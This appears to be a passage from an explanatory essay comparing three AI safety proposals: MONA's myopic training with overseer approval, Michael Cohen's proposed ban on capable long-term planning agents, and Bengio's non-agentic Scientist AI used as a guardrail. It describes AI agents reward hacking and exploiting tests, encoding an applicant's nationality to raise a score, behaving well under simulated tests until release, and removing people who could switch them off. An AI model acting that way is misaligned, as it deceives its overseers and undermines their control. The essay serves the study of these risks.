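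Heath tested the grid task with approval from a simple trained model instead of a perfect policy. In the best run, the agent never tampered with the camera, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Much of this difference may come from short training rather than the imperfect overseer, because this run had 1,536 training steps and the original runs had about a million. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. The absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper.

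### Replies and remaining gaps

In the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that their method will often make a system look worse, because it doesn't maximise the total reward that people measure. They think this is worth accepting for AI far more capable than people, when nobody can check whether a strange plan is good. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead, because reward hacking still did limited harm.

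That advice is now out of date. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes exploiting tests as common in software tasks and lists MONA among the remedies for agents. It is still unknown how much MONA would reduce performance on those tasks. Shah said in the comments on the post that the team had tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work, and that the core team had since moved on.

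One reader objected that a system trained this way would learn to produce actions that impress the overseer and achieve nothing. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An overseer who mistakenly approves a click on the menu can approve going back at the next step, so the agent is inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This reply is convincing for errors that show up quickly and are easy to reverse, but not for slower, less reversible ones, such as a company's overseer approving the wrong factory.

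Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't simply choose the actions. Shah pointed out that true performance rose during training in both language tasks, so the agent had learned to do something the starting model didn't. This is stronger evidence in the loan task, where the same model served as agent and monitor, than in the programming task, where the agent started with instructions to do badly.

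MONA removes the training incentive to plan long-term, but not the ability. In theory, a myopic agent doesn't need an accurate world model, but a language model trained with MONA keeps whatever it has learned about the world. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that such a system might still pursue long-term goals of its own, for example by taking a single step that commits it to a later course.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes another kind of myopic agent, cites a result by Krueger and colleagues that a discount factor of 0 can still leave an incentive for non-myopic behaviour. Developers could create such an incentive by accident if they trained many myopic systems, compared their results over a year and kept the best, because this would select for foresight.

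### A ban on capable planners

Michael Cohen, the lead author of the proposed ban, has also designed a myopic system. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he described an AI that works with one person in a sealed room and counts only the rewards it gets before the door opens. It may predict how its answers will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to influence its rewards. Cohen thinks people could build this system, but it couldn't interact quickly with the rest of the economy, which would make it inconvenient for many businesses.

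The ban is for systems without such limits, specifically algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner will be very good at maximising its reward, and that maximising reward over a long period includes removing threats to that reward, such as people who can withhold it or switch the system off. The conclusion applies only if the system has some way to succeed, and Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". He wants to ban the whole class above a certain level of capability because nobody knows how to tell the safe ones from the others.

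Cohen argues that testing can't settle the matter. Giving an agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, because the agent may take it. A simulated opportunity is safe, but an agent that recognises the simulation will behave well until its release. Suppose half of all agents would take a real opportunity. If those agents recognise a simulated one 10% of the time, passing the test lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous from 50% to 9%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, passing lowers the chance only to 47%. Cohen warns that years of successful tests on agents that can't recognise a test would provide no evidence about agents that can.

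Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them, including through mandatory reporting and limits on production. In the interview, Cohen said regulators could list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate the computing power and kind of training that could produce them, and forbid anything above that level. Systems that used less computing power or only imitated people would be exempt. Governments could relax the rules once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

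The press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (April 2024) notes that the team did not consider any existing system dangerous enough to threaten human survival. At the time, the longest tasks that AI agents could reliably finish were ones that take people minutes.

### Objections to the ban

The definition is hard to apply to the systems that companies build. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", because they got most of their ability from imitating human text and a little from reinforcement learning. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning makes an imitator a planner, and what counts as a "long" period.

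This is hard to answer by measuring the finished system. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) points out that the usual benchmarks for AI agents don't separate intelligence from agency. One of its examples is METR's time horizon, which can rise because short steps become more reliable.

Computing power is an even rougher guide, since a developer could use the same amount to train a weather model or a planner. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues for judging agents instead by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator could observe these more easily than long-term planning, but they are a different property. For example, an agent can process forms unsupervised for a month without planning anything. A planner can also advance a ten-year strategy by giving a person a single piece of advice.

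Competition is the other main difficulty, since even a small commercial advantage gives companies a reason to build planners and countries a reason to allow them. Cohen suggests treaties with ways to verify compliance, and limits on hardware exports to countries unlikely to comply. He concedes that a law strong enough to solve the problem may not be politically feasible yet, but says export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime.

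Later policy has stayed closer to those smaller steps. The EU's code of practice lists long-horizon planning as a possible source of risk for companies to consider, but doesn't limit such planning. California's bill SB 1047, which legislators were promoting when Cohen gave the interview, focused more on catastrophic damage than on loss of control, and the governor vetoed it that September.

Nobody has measured what would be lost under the ban, because the forbidden systems don't exist and can't be tested. The loss would be whatever they could do that permitted systems couldn't, including the benefits of safe planners banned by mistake. Cohen expects such mistakes and doubts that anyone will soon be able to separate safe planners precisely from dangerous ones.

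### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that makes forecasts but is not an agent. It would form theories to explain what it observes, and use them to estimate how likely each possible answer to a question is. It would not choose actions or have lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues expect it to speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety.

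However, a good predictor already has most of what a planner needs. A user could list the available actions, ask how likely each one is to make a company the market leader in ten years, take the action with the highest probability, and repeat this after each result. A short program could do the same without the user. The predictor and the program together would be a long-term planning agent, although neither is one alone. Cohen makes a similar point about systems that imitate people: someone might retrain them towards another objective and bring out abilities they had not shown before.

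Bengio and colleagues answer that the system itself has no goal for its predictions to serve. It doesn't generate its own next question or gain anything from the answer. Unlike an agent that prefers some futures to others, a predictor without preferences has no reason to deceive the person who consults it. But a system that people build around the predictor may not share this property. Preventing someone from adding the missing program would take restrictions on access or a law like the one Cohen and colleagues propose.

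In case developers build dangerous agents anyway, the paper suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Checking actions one at a time would not be enough. If the limit is 1% and an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 0.5% risk, every action passes, but the chance of serious harm at least once is about 39%. A harmful plan may also consist of steps that are harmless by themselves, like the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. A guardrail therefore has to forecast the results of a whole plan. It also has to predict what an action would cause, not just what tends to accompany it.

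The main drawback of Scientist AI is that people would have to do the planning. A scientist could ask which of ten experiments is most likely to settle a question, but would have to think of the ten, choose one and decide what to do if it failed. People would also have to supply the persistence that long tasks require, according to the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A system that only answers questions would therefore be a poor substitute for an agent at a company that wants to hand over a whole project, though a company that mainly wants better forecasts would lose little.

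### Comparing the prices

| | MONA | Ban on capable planners | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | The training incentive to prepare for later rewards | Whole systems above a limit | Goals and the choice of actions |
| What it keeps | Agents that follow plans an overseer can approve | Weaker planners and systems that imitate people | Prediction, explanation and checks on other systems |
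| Where long-range plans come from | The overseer's judgement | People and the systems still allowed | The person asking the questions |
| What is known about the price | Lower measured reward but better intended results in three small tasks; a large drop in one short test with a weaker overseer | Arguments only | Arguments only |

How much performance MONA appears to lose depends on which score is used. In the loan task, the ordinary model scored close to 1 and the MONA model about 0.4, so a bank that saw only those figures would choose the ordinary model. The bank would discover that model's bias only if it also tested whether nationality changed the decisions. MONA is therefore at a competitive disadvantage wherever customers can't tell whether a high score reflects good work.

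A developer could combine two of the proposals by using Scientist AI as the overseer in MONA. Scientist AI might forecast much better than a person, which would recover some of the plans that MONA gives up. But an accurate forecaster would also have predicted that passing on an applicant's nationality would raise the score in the loan task, and an overseer that approved whatever raised the score would have rewarded the AI for doing so. Someone would still have to judge whether the way a plan works is acceptable, and could do that only for plans that people can understand.
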